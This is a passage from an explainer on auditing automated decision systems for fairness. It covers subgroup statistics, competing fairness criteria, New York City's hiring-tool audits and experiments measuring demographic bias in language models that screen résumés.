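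To test the measures, the researchers trained models on 18 datasets while gradually adding people from the subgroup that determined the score. Both scores tended to rise, even the optimist's, so the researchers found no sign of a perverse incentive. But the experiment measured accuracy, which usually improves with more training data. Selection rates don't tend to rise in the same way, so an employer with a biased tool could still pass the optimist's test by keeping few records.

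Under the pessimist's approach, a fair system can fail because one subgroup is small. The approach makes most sense where approving a harmful system would be worse than delaying a fair one.

### Dropping or merging small subgroups

Analysts often leave small subgroups out or combine them into a category such as "other". In the diabetes data, removing every subgroup with fewer than 25 patients would discard nearly half of the 32 subgroups. Lum and colleagues object that this can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. It also lets an organisation avoid scrutiny of the subgroups on which it has collected the least data. New York's rule at least requires auditors to publish the counts for any category they exclude.

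A rate based on a handful of people can mislead readers, but auditors can address this by publishing the count and a suitable interval instead of dropping the subgroup. Someone who sees "7 of 17, between 18% and 65%" is unlikely to mistake 41.2% for a precise figure, and later audits can add to the count. Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold a result, since a very small count could reveal what happened to an individual. Even then, an auditor can analyse the subgroup privately and say publicly that it exists.

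Merging small subgroups reduces statistical noise, but the resulting rate describes a different group. Combining the three smallest subgroups in the résumé example (Native American men, Native American women and Pacific Islander women) gives 33 selected out of 73, with an interval from 34% to 57%. That interval is about half as wide as the one for Native American women alone, but it covers people who may have little in common. Combining only Native American men and women gives a wider interval, from 29% to 59%, but the rate has a much clearer meaning.

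Either merger treats the combined subgroups as if they had the same true rate. Structured regression assumes only that related subgroups are likely to have similar rates, and the data can override that assumption. Regression is usually the better choice when an auditor has enough subgroups to fit a formula. With only a few subgroups, the auditor can merge along a single attribute and also publish the separate counts. The auditor can also combine several years of decisions if the tool and the applicants have stayed much the same.

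## What does a gap between groups show, and what can it not show?

Selection rates alone don't show what caused a gap between groups, even when the gap is too large to be due to chance. Much of the argument over statistical parity is about what to conclude when the groups' recorded qualifications differ.

### The case against parity

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the records count 50 of the men and 30 of the women as suitable. The base rates are 50% and 30%. A perfect predictor selects exactly those 80 people. Its true positive rate is 100% for both groups and its false positive rate is zero for both, but the parity gap is 20 percentage points and women's impact ratio is 0.6. Closing the gap requires mistakes:

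| | Men selected | Women selected | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 50 | 30 | None |
| Raise women's rate | 50 | 50 | 20 unsuitable women selected |
| Lower men's rate | 30 | 30 | 20 suitable men rejected |
| Meet in the middle | 40 | 40 | 10 suitable men rejected, 10 unsuitable women selected |

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove that under statistical parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in their base rates. This is because a group's selection rate can't differ from its base rate by more than its error rate. Here the base rates differ by 20 points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. If that group is small, its errors may barely raise the overall error rate. A partial correction leads to fewer errors. Selecting 50 men and 40 women satisfies the four-fifths rule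 with only 10 mistakes.

A different objection is that parity can require different standards for different groups. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) study pretrial detention in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They prove that the rule that best balances preventing violent crime against the burdens of detention applies one risk cut-off to everyone, but the best rule that satisfies parity generally needs a separate cut-off for each race. A court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6, so two people with the same risk could get different outcomes because of their race.

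### The reply: labels can be wrong

A perfect predictor reproduces the labels, but the labels can be wrong. Suppose that 50 of the 100 women are suitable, but the labels come from past managers who wrongly rejected 20 of them. The predictor still selects 30 women. Its true positive rate for women is 100% measured against the labels, but 60% measured against actual suitability. The whole parity gap comes from discrimination, and selecting the other 20 suitable women would close it without any real mistakes.

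But parity doesn't ensure that the employer finds those 20 women. If the employer picks 20 at random from the 70 women recorded as unsuitable, it will select about 6 who are suitable and 14 who aren't. An employer with biased labels therefore needs better evidence of who is suitable, as well as a higher selection rate for women.

The tutorial *Measuring Group Fairness* gives two possible reasons for wanting parity. Someone might believe that the groups are equally qualified and the records are wrong, or that their qualifications differ because of unequal opportunities that people couldn't control. Fairlearn's documentation warns that if neither is true, parity may not be a meaningful measure of fairness.

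Evidence can help settle whether the records are wrong. For example, an employer could ask assessors to mark work samples without knowing who produced them. Whether an employer should compensate for unequal opportunities is a moral question that can't be settled by improving the labels.

The objection to parity is therefore strongest when the labels come from a reliable measurement that earlier decision-makers couldn't influence, such as a laboratory test for a disease, and when mistakes do serious harm. The reply is strongest when the labels are themselves past decisions, such as whom a company hired, or when the system gives out opportunities that help people become qualified, such as training places.

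The COMPAS data fall between these cases. About 52% of the African-American defendants and 39% of the white defendants were re-arrested within two years, a gap of 13 points. The gap in medium- or high-risk ratings is 25 points, nearly twice as large. But re-arrest is not the same as reoffending, and racist policing could account for some or all of the 13 points. The data alone can't show how much.

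### Criteria that cannot hold together

When base rates differ between groups, some fairness criteria are incompatible. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove three such results for systems that output scores. In these results, parity and equal error rates must hold at every cut-off, and equal calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of a favourable label in both groups.

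| Criteria required together | What is possible if base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Parity and equal error rates | Only scores that carry no information about the label |
| Equal error rates and equal calibration | Only perfect predictions |
| Parity and equal calibration | Nothing |

If each score matches the actual chance of the outcome in both groups, so that 0.7 means a 70% chance, and both groups have the same mix of scores, then their base rates must be equal.

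Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had already proved a version of the second result that requires only equal average scores among people with the same label. They also showed that scores can come close to meeting the criteria only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the conflict from a formula that connects the rates:

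false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate

Precision is the share of selected people who are suitable. If precision is 80% and the true positive rate is 60% in both groups, the false positive rate is 15% in a group with a base rate of 50% and 6.4% in a group with a base rate of 30%. An employer that equalises precision and true positive rates across two such groups will therefore have different false positive rates.

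This explains a dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica objected in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. In the tutorial's version of the data, 42% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants in this category had that label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were broadly correct. Because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, no imperfect tool could have satisfied both sides.

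Adding more criteria doesn't solve the problem either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, a system can satisfy any finite checklist of the criteria they consider and still violate another one. Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data can count as a violation, even one that harms no one, so an auditor still has to judge which differences matter.

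### Comparing people with the same qualifications

Conditional statistical parity requires equal selection rates among people who share some relevant attribute, such as a qualification or the job they applied for:

P(selected | group a, attribute = v) = P(selected | group b, attribute = v)

This must hold for every value v. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of detaining Black and white defendants at equal rates among those with the same number of prior convictions. The department-by-department analysis of Berkeley admissions is another such comparison.

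The choice of attribute can hide discrimination. Suppose a company uses software to choose staff for promotion, and the software selects half of the senior staff and a tenth of the junior staff, regardless of sex:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Senior staff | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Junior staff | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All staff | 34 of 100 (34%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

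There is no gap within each grade, so grade fully accounts for the overall ratio of 0.53. This explanation may be a good defence if men and women reached senior grades fairly and the new role requires senior experience. But if managers had kept women out of senior grades, the overall gap would be a later effect of that discrimination, and comparing people within grades would not justify it.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

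According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), an attribute is legitimate to hold fixed if ethics, law or both can justify it. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that choosing these attributes gives decision-makers a way to game the test, and recommends leaving the choice to legal experts or specialists in the field. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) cites a proposal that courts should choose the attributes case by case.

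A good attribute to hold fixed is a qualification that the job actually requires and that the employer had no part in granting, such as a nursing licence for a nursing post. Job grades, salaries and performance ratings are riskier because the employer's managers set them. Attributes that closely track group membership are worse still. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) notes that holding an attribute fixed allows a system to discriminate based on it, which is a problem if the attribute is a proxy for the protected one. If a tool marks down graduates of women's colleges, comparing men and women from the same college can't reveal it, because those colleges have few or no male graduates.

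Leaving out a relevant attribute causes the opposite error. A hospital that rejects unlicensed applicants could appear to discriminate against whichever group has fewer licensed applicants. An auditor can reduce both risks by choosing the attributes before seeing the results and publishing the unadjusted gap beside the adjusted one. Readers can then see how much of the gap each attribute explains and decide whether they accept the explanation.

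Holding other protected attributes fixed can also help. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) studies AI models that write reports on chest X-rays. In its hospital data, the mix of ages differs by sex and race, so a gap between age groups could partly be a gap between sexes or races. The paper therefore compares age groups only among patients of the same race and gender, such as younger and older Black women. Even then, LLaVA-Rad, an existing model, had an age gap of 10.4 points on a 100-point measure of the reports' clinical content.

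The mix of race and gender therefore can't explain the whole age gap. But the roughly 2,500 test images cover 30 combinations of age, race and gender, so chance may have inflated the figure. Older patients' X-rays may also be harder to describe, which this comparison doesn't account for. The gap is in report quality, not selection rates, but the same kind of comparison works for both.

### Causal graphs

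What an analyst should hold fixed depends on why the subgroups differ. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) represents the possible reasons as causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The graphs connect the features a model uses, the true label and subgroup membership. The researchers assume that some unrecorded factor, such as living conditions, varies between subgroups, rather than treating membership itself as a cause.

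There are four basic cases, shown here with invented examples:

| Graph | What differs between subgroups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The features, but not the outcomes of people with the same features | One subgroup has less training, but equally trained people perform equally well |
| Outcome shift | The outcomes of people with the same features, but not the features | Training is equal, but one subgroup gets less support at work and performs worse |
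| Label shift | How common the label is, but not the features of people who have it | A disease is more common in one subgroup, but its symptoms are the same |
| Presentation shift | The features of people with the label, but not how common it is | A disease is equally common, but its symptoms differ |

In the first two cases, the features influence the label, the way training influences performance. In the other two, the label influences the features, the way a disease causes symptoms. Two more graphs each combine the two cases from one pair.

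### Why equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness

Pfohl and colleagues consider the best possible model, which gives each person the true probability of a favourable label given the available information. They assume at first that the data represent the population properly and that accurate predictions for every subgroup serve fairness. Even so, none of the six graphs guarantees that this model will perform equally well for every subgroup.

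Suppose a tool predicts who will pass a training course and selects everyone with more than a 50% chance. In subgroup A, half of the people have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. In subgroup B, half have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance. The tool knows these probabilities exactly:

| | Base rate | Selection rate | Accuracy | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup A | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
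| Subgroup B | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

No tool with the same information could be more accurate for B, so equalising accuracy would require worse predictions for A. The gap may be a good reason to collect more informative data about B, but it isn't evidence that the tool uses the data it has badly. A lower error rate doesn't always mean better predictions, either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that making predictions about a group less accurate can sometimes lower its false positive rate.

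Calibration is a more dependable sign of a well-fitted model. The best model that uses subgroup membership is calibrated for every subgroup in all six graphs. The best model without that information is guaranteed to be calibrated for every subgroup only under covariate shift. Equal true and false positive rates across subgroups are guaranteed only under label shift, and only if the model ignores subgroup membership.

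### Selection bias

These results change if the data leave some people out. Selection bias arises when a person's chance of being in the dataset depends on characteristics that matter to the analysis. For example, an employer has performance records only for the people it hired.

If inclusion in the data depends only on features or subgroup membership, the best subgroup-aware model remains calibrated in the full population. If inclusion depends only on the true label, the model's probabilities are wrong, but a given score still corresponds to the same true probability in every subgroup. If inclusion depends on the label together with features or membership, neither property is guaranteed.

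In one simulation, the dataset keeps 80% of the people with unfavourable labels in both subgroups. It keeps 50% of those with favourable labels in one subgroup, but only 25% in the other. Among people who really have a 50% chance of a favourable label, 38% of those left in the first subgroup have one, compared with 24% in the second. A model trained and tested on these data would learn the wrong probabilities but still look well calibrated. An employer using the model with a cut-off of 30% would select people from the first subgroup and reject equally suitable people from the second. To find the error, an auditor needs to know how people entered the dataset.

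### Weighted comparisons

To find out what explains a difference in performance, Pfohl and colleagues adjust for a control variable:

1. Choose the variable to hold fixed, which can be the features, the true label or the model's score.
2. Weight everyone in the population by the probability that a person with their value of that variable belongs to the subgroup. This gives the population the same mix of values as the subgroup.
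3. Calculate the model's weighted average performance.
4. Subtract that figure from the model's actual performance on the subgroup.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate for people with degrees and 70% accurate for everyone else. Half of the population have degrees, but only 20% of one subgroup do. The model's accuracy is 80% overall and 74% for the subgroup. If the population is weighted so that 20% have degrees, its figure is also 74%, so the difference in degrees fully explains the 6-point shortfall. If the two figures still differed after weighting by more than chance could explain, something else would have to contribute to the gap.

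This conditional independence test checks whether subgroup membership still matters once the control variable is known. If the model uses only the features, holding them fixed tests whether people with the same features have the same chance of a favourable label in every subgroup. Holding the score fixed tests for equal calibration.

The simulations generally matched the theory. The researchers also analysed Californian census data by race and ethnicity. Features explained more of the performance differences in a model that predicted income than in one that predicted enrolment in public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every subgroup.

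Under covariate shift, even a very poor model passes the test that holds features fixed if it ignores subgroup membership, so a pass can be misleading. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using such tests alongside ordinary subgroup results.

### What carries over to selection rates

Most of these results concern performance measures, such as accuracy, which compare predictions with true labels. Selection rates don't depend on labels, so the same tests can mean something different:

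| Held fixed | When a performance gap disappears | When a selection-rate gap disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Under covariate shift, if the model ignores subgroup membership | Whenever the model ignores subgroup membership |
| True label | Under label shift, if the model ignores subgroup membership | Whenever true and false positive rates are equal |
| Score | When scores are equally calibrated | Always, if everyone has the same cut-off |

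A model that uses only the features gives the same score to everyone with the same features, so holding all the features fixed must remove any gap in its selection rates, whichever graph is correct. Pfohl and colleagues report that selection rates followed the same pattern as performance measures in their simulations, but that can't be right for models that ignore subgroup membership, because any gap that remains with the features held fixed can only be estimation error.

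The general warning still applies, because even the best possible model can violate parity. Parity also doesn't show that a model is accurate. Under outcome shift, the subgroups have identical features, so a model that ignores membership selects them at exactly equal rates. Its probabilities can still be too high for one subgroup and too low for the other.

The weighting method also offers a practical way to check conditional parity when the auditor needs to hold several attributes fixed. But the auditor should include only attributes that are legitimate reasons for a difference, because holding fixed everything the model uses would make the gap disappear even if the model discriminated through a proxy such as postcode.

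## What have subgroup breakdowns shown about automated hiring?

The largest public collection of subgroup results for real hiring tools comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen people with automated tools to have an independent auditor test each tool every year and to post a summary of the results. Researchers have also audited a complete hiring process in Barcelona and tested how language models evaluate résumés that differ only in a name or a date.

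### What New York's law leaves out

The law requires audits to cover sex and race, but not disability or age, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that almost no auditor analyzed additional categories. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish one far below 0.8 and keep using the tool, although the figure could help someone sue under other laws.

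Published results often leave out the smallest subgroups. New York City allows audit reports to omit impact ratios for categories with less than 2% of the data, and *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found that 20% of ratios were omitted under this exception. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit. When Wright and colleagues contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

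### What the published audits show

The city keeps no central list of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, software vendors and auditors. They saved permanent copies because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. By November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

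In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. If the law had required results by sex alone, no tool in the collection would have had a ratio below 0.8.

In 41% of the sets of results with at least one low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. In the other 59%, the groups with the highest and lowest rates varied. Chance probably accounts for some of these low ratios, because a full audit has 23 ratios and some of the subgroups are very small.

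An earlier study seems to contradict the 53% figure. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports, 13 of them distinct. Nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8. The paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but these counts put it at nearly 98%.

One study's figure is the share of ratios below 0.8, and the other's is the share of audits with at least one such ratio. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one. The rest of the difference between the two figures could easily come from the larger and later sample.

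### Test data and pooled data

Three-quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there aren't enough real records. In one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, and in another, the data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit can show how the tool treats real people. The remaining 9% didn't make clear which kind of data they used.

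Auditors who use real records may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Employers choose their own cut-offs and attract different applicants, so the pooled ratios may not match those of any single employer.

Pooling may also explain why some audits contained identical results. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Burlington and Citizens on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to draw on some of the same analyses. The 116 audits therefore provide fewer than 116 independent tests.

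An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio that did. Most of these came from a single auditing firm, whose method of combining data sometimes used a comparison group that didn't have the highest rate.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The reported ratios leave these people out, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the unknown applicants, x in number, belonged to one group:

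lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + x)

highest possible rate = (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

They then divided these rates by the highest group's reported rate. In New York's résumé example, where x is 250, the method gives these ranges:

| | Reported ratio | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.17 |
| Black applicants | 0.84 | 0.51 | 1.27 |
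| Native American women | 0.79 | 0.05 | 1.84 |

Reported ratios are less reliable for smaller groups. Under this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8.

The unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to the same group. If they instead have the same mix of race and sex as the known applicants, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 falls to 28%. In the résumé example, the lowest possible ratio for Black applicants rises from 0.51 to 0.77.

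Both percentages are worst cases, calculated as if the tool had rejected all of a group's unknown members, so they don't estimate how many tools really fall below four-fifths. Employers could narrow the ranges by publishing how many unknown applicants the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Published audits probably show better results than hiring tools in general would. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

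An employer with a bad result has a reason not to disclose it, because a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the maximum fine. That fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year.

The city's enforcement has done little to change this calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible for the law. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

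Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 17 concerned matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and public posting. The 17 are therefore evidence of poor compliance and don't show that the tools were biased. The two authors write for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law and so has an interest in how strictly the city enforces it.

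The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, which matters because applicants rarely know that a tool has assessed them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### A complete hiring process

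New York's audits cover the tool but not the people who use it. Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona's public employment agency covers both. The agency's staff use a commercial platform that lets them filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency keeps no record of when they do.

Overall results for men and women were similar, with women making up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. Besides the gap in mid-salary jobs, larger gaps appeared in shortlisting for full-time jobs and among older candidates:

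| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 (women ÷ men) |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Galdón-Clavell describes women aged 46 to 55 as facing "compounded disadvantage", but this compares them with men of the same age. Candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group. The gap between men and women does not widen steadily with age. Women's ratio is 0.94 at ages 16–25, 0.87 at 26–35 and 0.93 at 36–45, then falls in the oldest group.

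The worst result was for non-binary candidates, whose shortlisting rate was 3.5% (10 of 285 records), compared with 11.9% for men. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval, about 6%, is roughly half the men's rate. However, one person can have several records, so the 285 records may represent far fewer people, and the evidence is weaker than the interval implies.

The agency's data don't include skills or experience, and 24% of records lack the candidate's gender. The audit therefore can't show whether the gaps come from the platform, the staff, the employers' requirements or differences between the candidates.

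### Identical résumés with different names

Researchers can remove other differences between candidates by changing only the name on a résumé and comparing the decisions. Economists have long done this with real employers. In a 2004 US study, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks (invitations to the next stage) than those with Black-sounding names.

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan studied language models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%. Black men fared worst, and in some comparisons the models favoured the other group every time.

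More recent chatbots often lean the other way. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to answer yes or no to candidates for 6,006 real entry-level job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed by race, and 13 of the models judged 48,048 pairs that differed by gender. These are six of the results, in percentage points:

| Model | White rate minus Black rate | Men's rate minus women's rate |
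|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | −0.4 (not significant) | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.1 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.6 | −0.7 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favour white or male names significantly. Later models all favoured Black names or female names, or showed no clear preference. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but the evidence for the original bias comes from a single model.

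Most of the gaps are small, and the study could detect them only because it was so large. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which approved only about 25% of candidates. Its gap of 5.8 points implies rates of roughly 22% for men and 28% for women, an impact ratio of 0.79, which is the only one of the 27 implied ratios below four-fifths.

The gender test used Black and white names for both men and women, but the paper reports only the pooled rates. A model could favour Black women and penalise Black men, and the published figures wouldn't show it.

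### Results by race and gender together

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) calculates scoring rates and impact ratios for subgroups, much as a New York audit would:

| Model | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Match Score | 0.96 | 0.91 |

DeepSeek R1 has the best result by race of the general-purpose models but ties for the worst by subgroup. Its result by race is just above the four-fifths threshold, so an auditor who checked only race would have passed it.

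Match Score is the researchers' own hiring product, so they had a commercial interest in the comparison. The language models' gaps could come from bias in the models, as the researchers claim, or from differences in qualifications between the groups of real candidates in the data. This test can't separate the two explanations, unlike the experiments with identical résumés.

Removing names from résumés may not stop models from favouring some groups. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested models on anonymised résumés that contained subtle cultural clues to the candidate's background. The models ranked eight subgroups (Chinese, Caucasian, Indian and Malay men and women). When the models compared résumés in pairs, Chinese men had an average rank of 1.3, close to first place, while Indian candidates averaged about 6.6. When the models scored résumés and drew up a shortlist, Malay women ranked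 last, also with an average of 6.6.

Ethnicity influenced the overall order more than gender did, and the pattern was consistent across models. But the lowest-ranked subgroup changed with the task, even though the résumés carried the same kinds of clues. A single test could therefore misidentify the subgroup most at risk.

### Age and rejection by many models at once

Most résumé experiments vary race and gender but not age. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) varied all three in *Monocultural Biases*, giving eight subgroups. They also asked how often nearly every model rejects the same person, because an applicant rejected by one employer can try another, but may be rejected everywhere if all the employers' models agree.

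The experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers generated 760 hiring choices across 76 occupations, each with a vacancy and two plausible candidates.
2. They made eight versions of one candidate, changing the name to signal race and gender and the graduation year to signal an age of either 22–35 or 45–58.
3. Each model chose between the two candidates 20 times per version, with the order reversed half the time.
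4. The researchers counted a candidate as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of ten models chose that candidate less than half the time.

They tested ten openly available models from different developers, both as "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, and after the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. This is how often the models excluded candidates:

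| | Base models | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded subgroup | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded subgroup | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Exclusion tripled mainly because the trained models agreed more about which candidate suited the job. This agreement helps employers find good applicants, but it leaves weaker applicants with fewer chances elsewhere. Qualifications explained about ten times as much of the variation in the trained models' choices as race, gender and age combined.

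Subgroups differed more by age than by race or gender. The trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates on average and 14.5% of younger ones, so older candidates were 1.4 times as likely to be excluded. The rates for candidates who were not excluded are 79.9% and 85.5%, a ratio of 0.93, which would easily pass the four-fifths rule.

All ten trained models chose older candidates less often than younger ones. The penalty ranged from about 1 percentage point for Qwen 3.5 to 13 points for GLM 4. It was much the same for Black and white candidates and for men and women, so the effects of age, race and gender were mostly additive in this experiment. Further training did the most harm on age, lowering the callback rate for older candidates by 3.6 points relative to younger ones. Eight of the ten models moved in that direction.

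The profiles listed only one job title, a degree and a few skills, so an older candidate had no way to show a longer career. Full résumés might reduce the penalty for older candidates or even give them an advantage. The models were also small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

### Why studies disagree about which group is favoured

Other research on age seems to show the opposite bias. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, published in *Nature*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that the internet portrays women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. They then asked ChatGPT to write nearly 40,000 résumés, for 54 occupations according to Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*.

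In a summary for the University of California, Walsh reports that ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger on average than the men and gave them less work experience. It also rated older men as more qualified. This is compatible with the penalty that Bone and colleagues found, because ChatGPT had written longer careers for the men, while the other experiment indicated age only through an earlier graduation date.

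Asking a model for its opinion gives a different result again. *BiasLab* (2026) measured how far ten models agreed that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and how far they agreed with the same claim about older workers. All ten disagreed with the claim favouring younger workers, and nine leaned towards older workers overall. An employer who relied on these answers could wrongly conclude that a model wouldn't penalise older applicants.

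The options given to a model can also change the result. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) presented models with two equally qualified candidates. For software engineering jobs, the models selected white candidates more often than Black candidates when they could decline to choose, but not when they had to pick someone. The models selected women at a higher rate than men in both versions. A forced choice turns even a slight preference into a decision, and real employers are rarely limited to two candidates.

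The quality of the résumé matters too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same résumés with and without names. One version of Gemini gave an underqualified candidate a lower score when the résumé had either a man's or a woman's name. One version of Claude gave a well-qualified candidate a higher score with either. A test that only compared men with women could have missed both effects.

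Results for gender are more consistent than those for race, at least among recent chatbots. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that women scored higher on average than identically qualified men in a Japanese setting too, across 2,976 comparisons. The preference was statistically significant in four of the five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not in Llama 3.3 70B. The average effect was small, about a fifth of the typical variation between the two scores in a pair.

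Changing the job, the instructions or the answer format can reverse the results of these experiments, so none of them can show that a model is fair for every employer. Employers need to test the tool as they will use it, taking into account the ages, names and backgrounds of their own applicants.

### The law in late 2026

US federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing cases based on unequal effects. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give such enforcement low priority, and the EEOC then told its staff to close the remaining complaints of this kind. The Justice Department continued this policy in June 2026 with an opinion against the 1978 guidelines, which the EEOC plans to withdraw.

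The order doesn't repeal the laws Congress passed, so applicants can still sue. The most important case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. In May 2025 a federal court in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide claim of age discrimination. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a judge ruled that the company must also face claims on behalf of Black applicants and women. These rulings let the case continue but don't establish that the software discriminates.

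Some states are adding rules while the federal government removes them. Illinois has banned discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Employers there have good reason to keep testing their tools, whatever the EEOC does.

If the EEOC abolishes the EEO-1 report, New York City may need to write its own list of categories for its audits. That would also be a convenient time to add age.

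The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk and requires their developers to manage risks and monitor the systems in use. Galdón-Clavell reports that a package agreed in May 2026 postponed the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

European data protection law restricts the use of some of the information needed to test for bias. It treats ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation as sensitive data, but not sex or age. An auditor can therefore calculate rates for women over 60 more easily than for Black women or disabled women.

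The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, who may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if it is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would suffice. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A developer that wants to recheck the same subgroups a year later may have to collect the data again.

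## When a system is made fairer, which groups gain and which lose?

A mitigation method can narrow a gap in selection rates by selecting more of the worse-off group, fewer of the better-off group, or both. Most fairness scores measure only the size of the remaining gap, so they don't show which of these changes occurred.

### Splitting a narrowed gap into gains and losses

The amount by which a gap narrows is the sum of two changes:

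narrowing = fall in the better-off group's rate + rise in the worse-off group's rate

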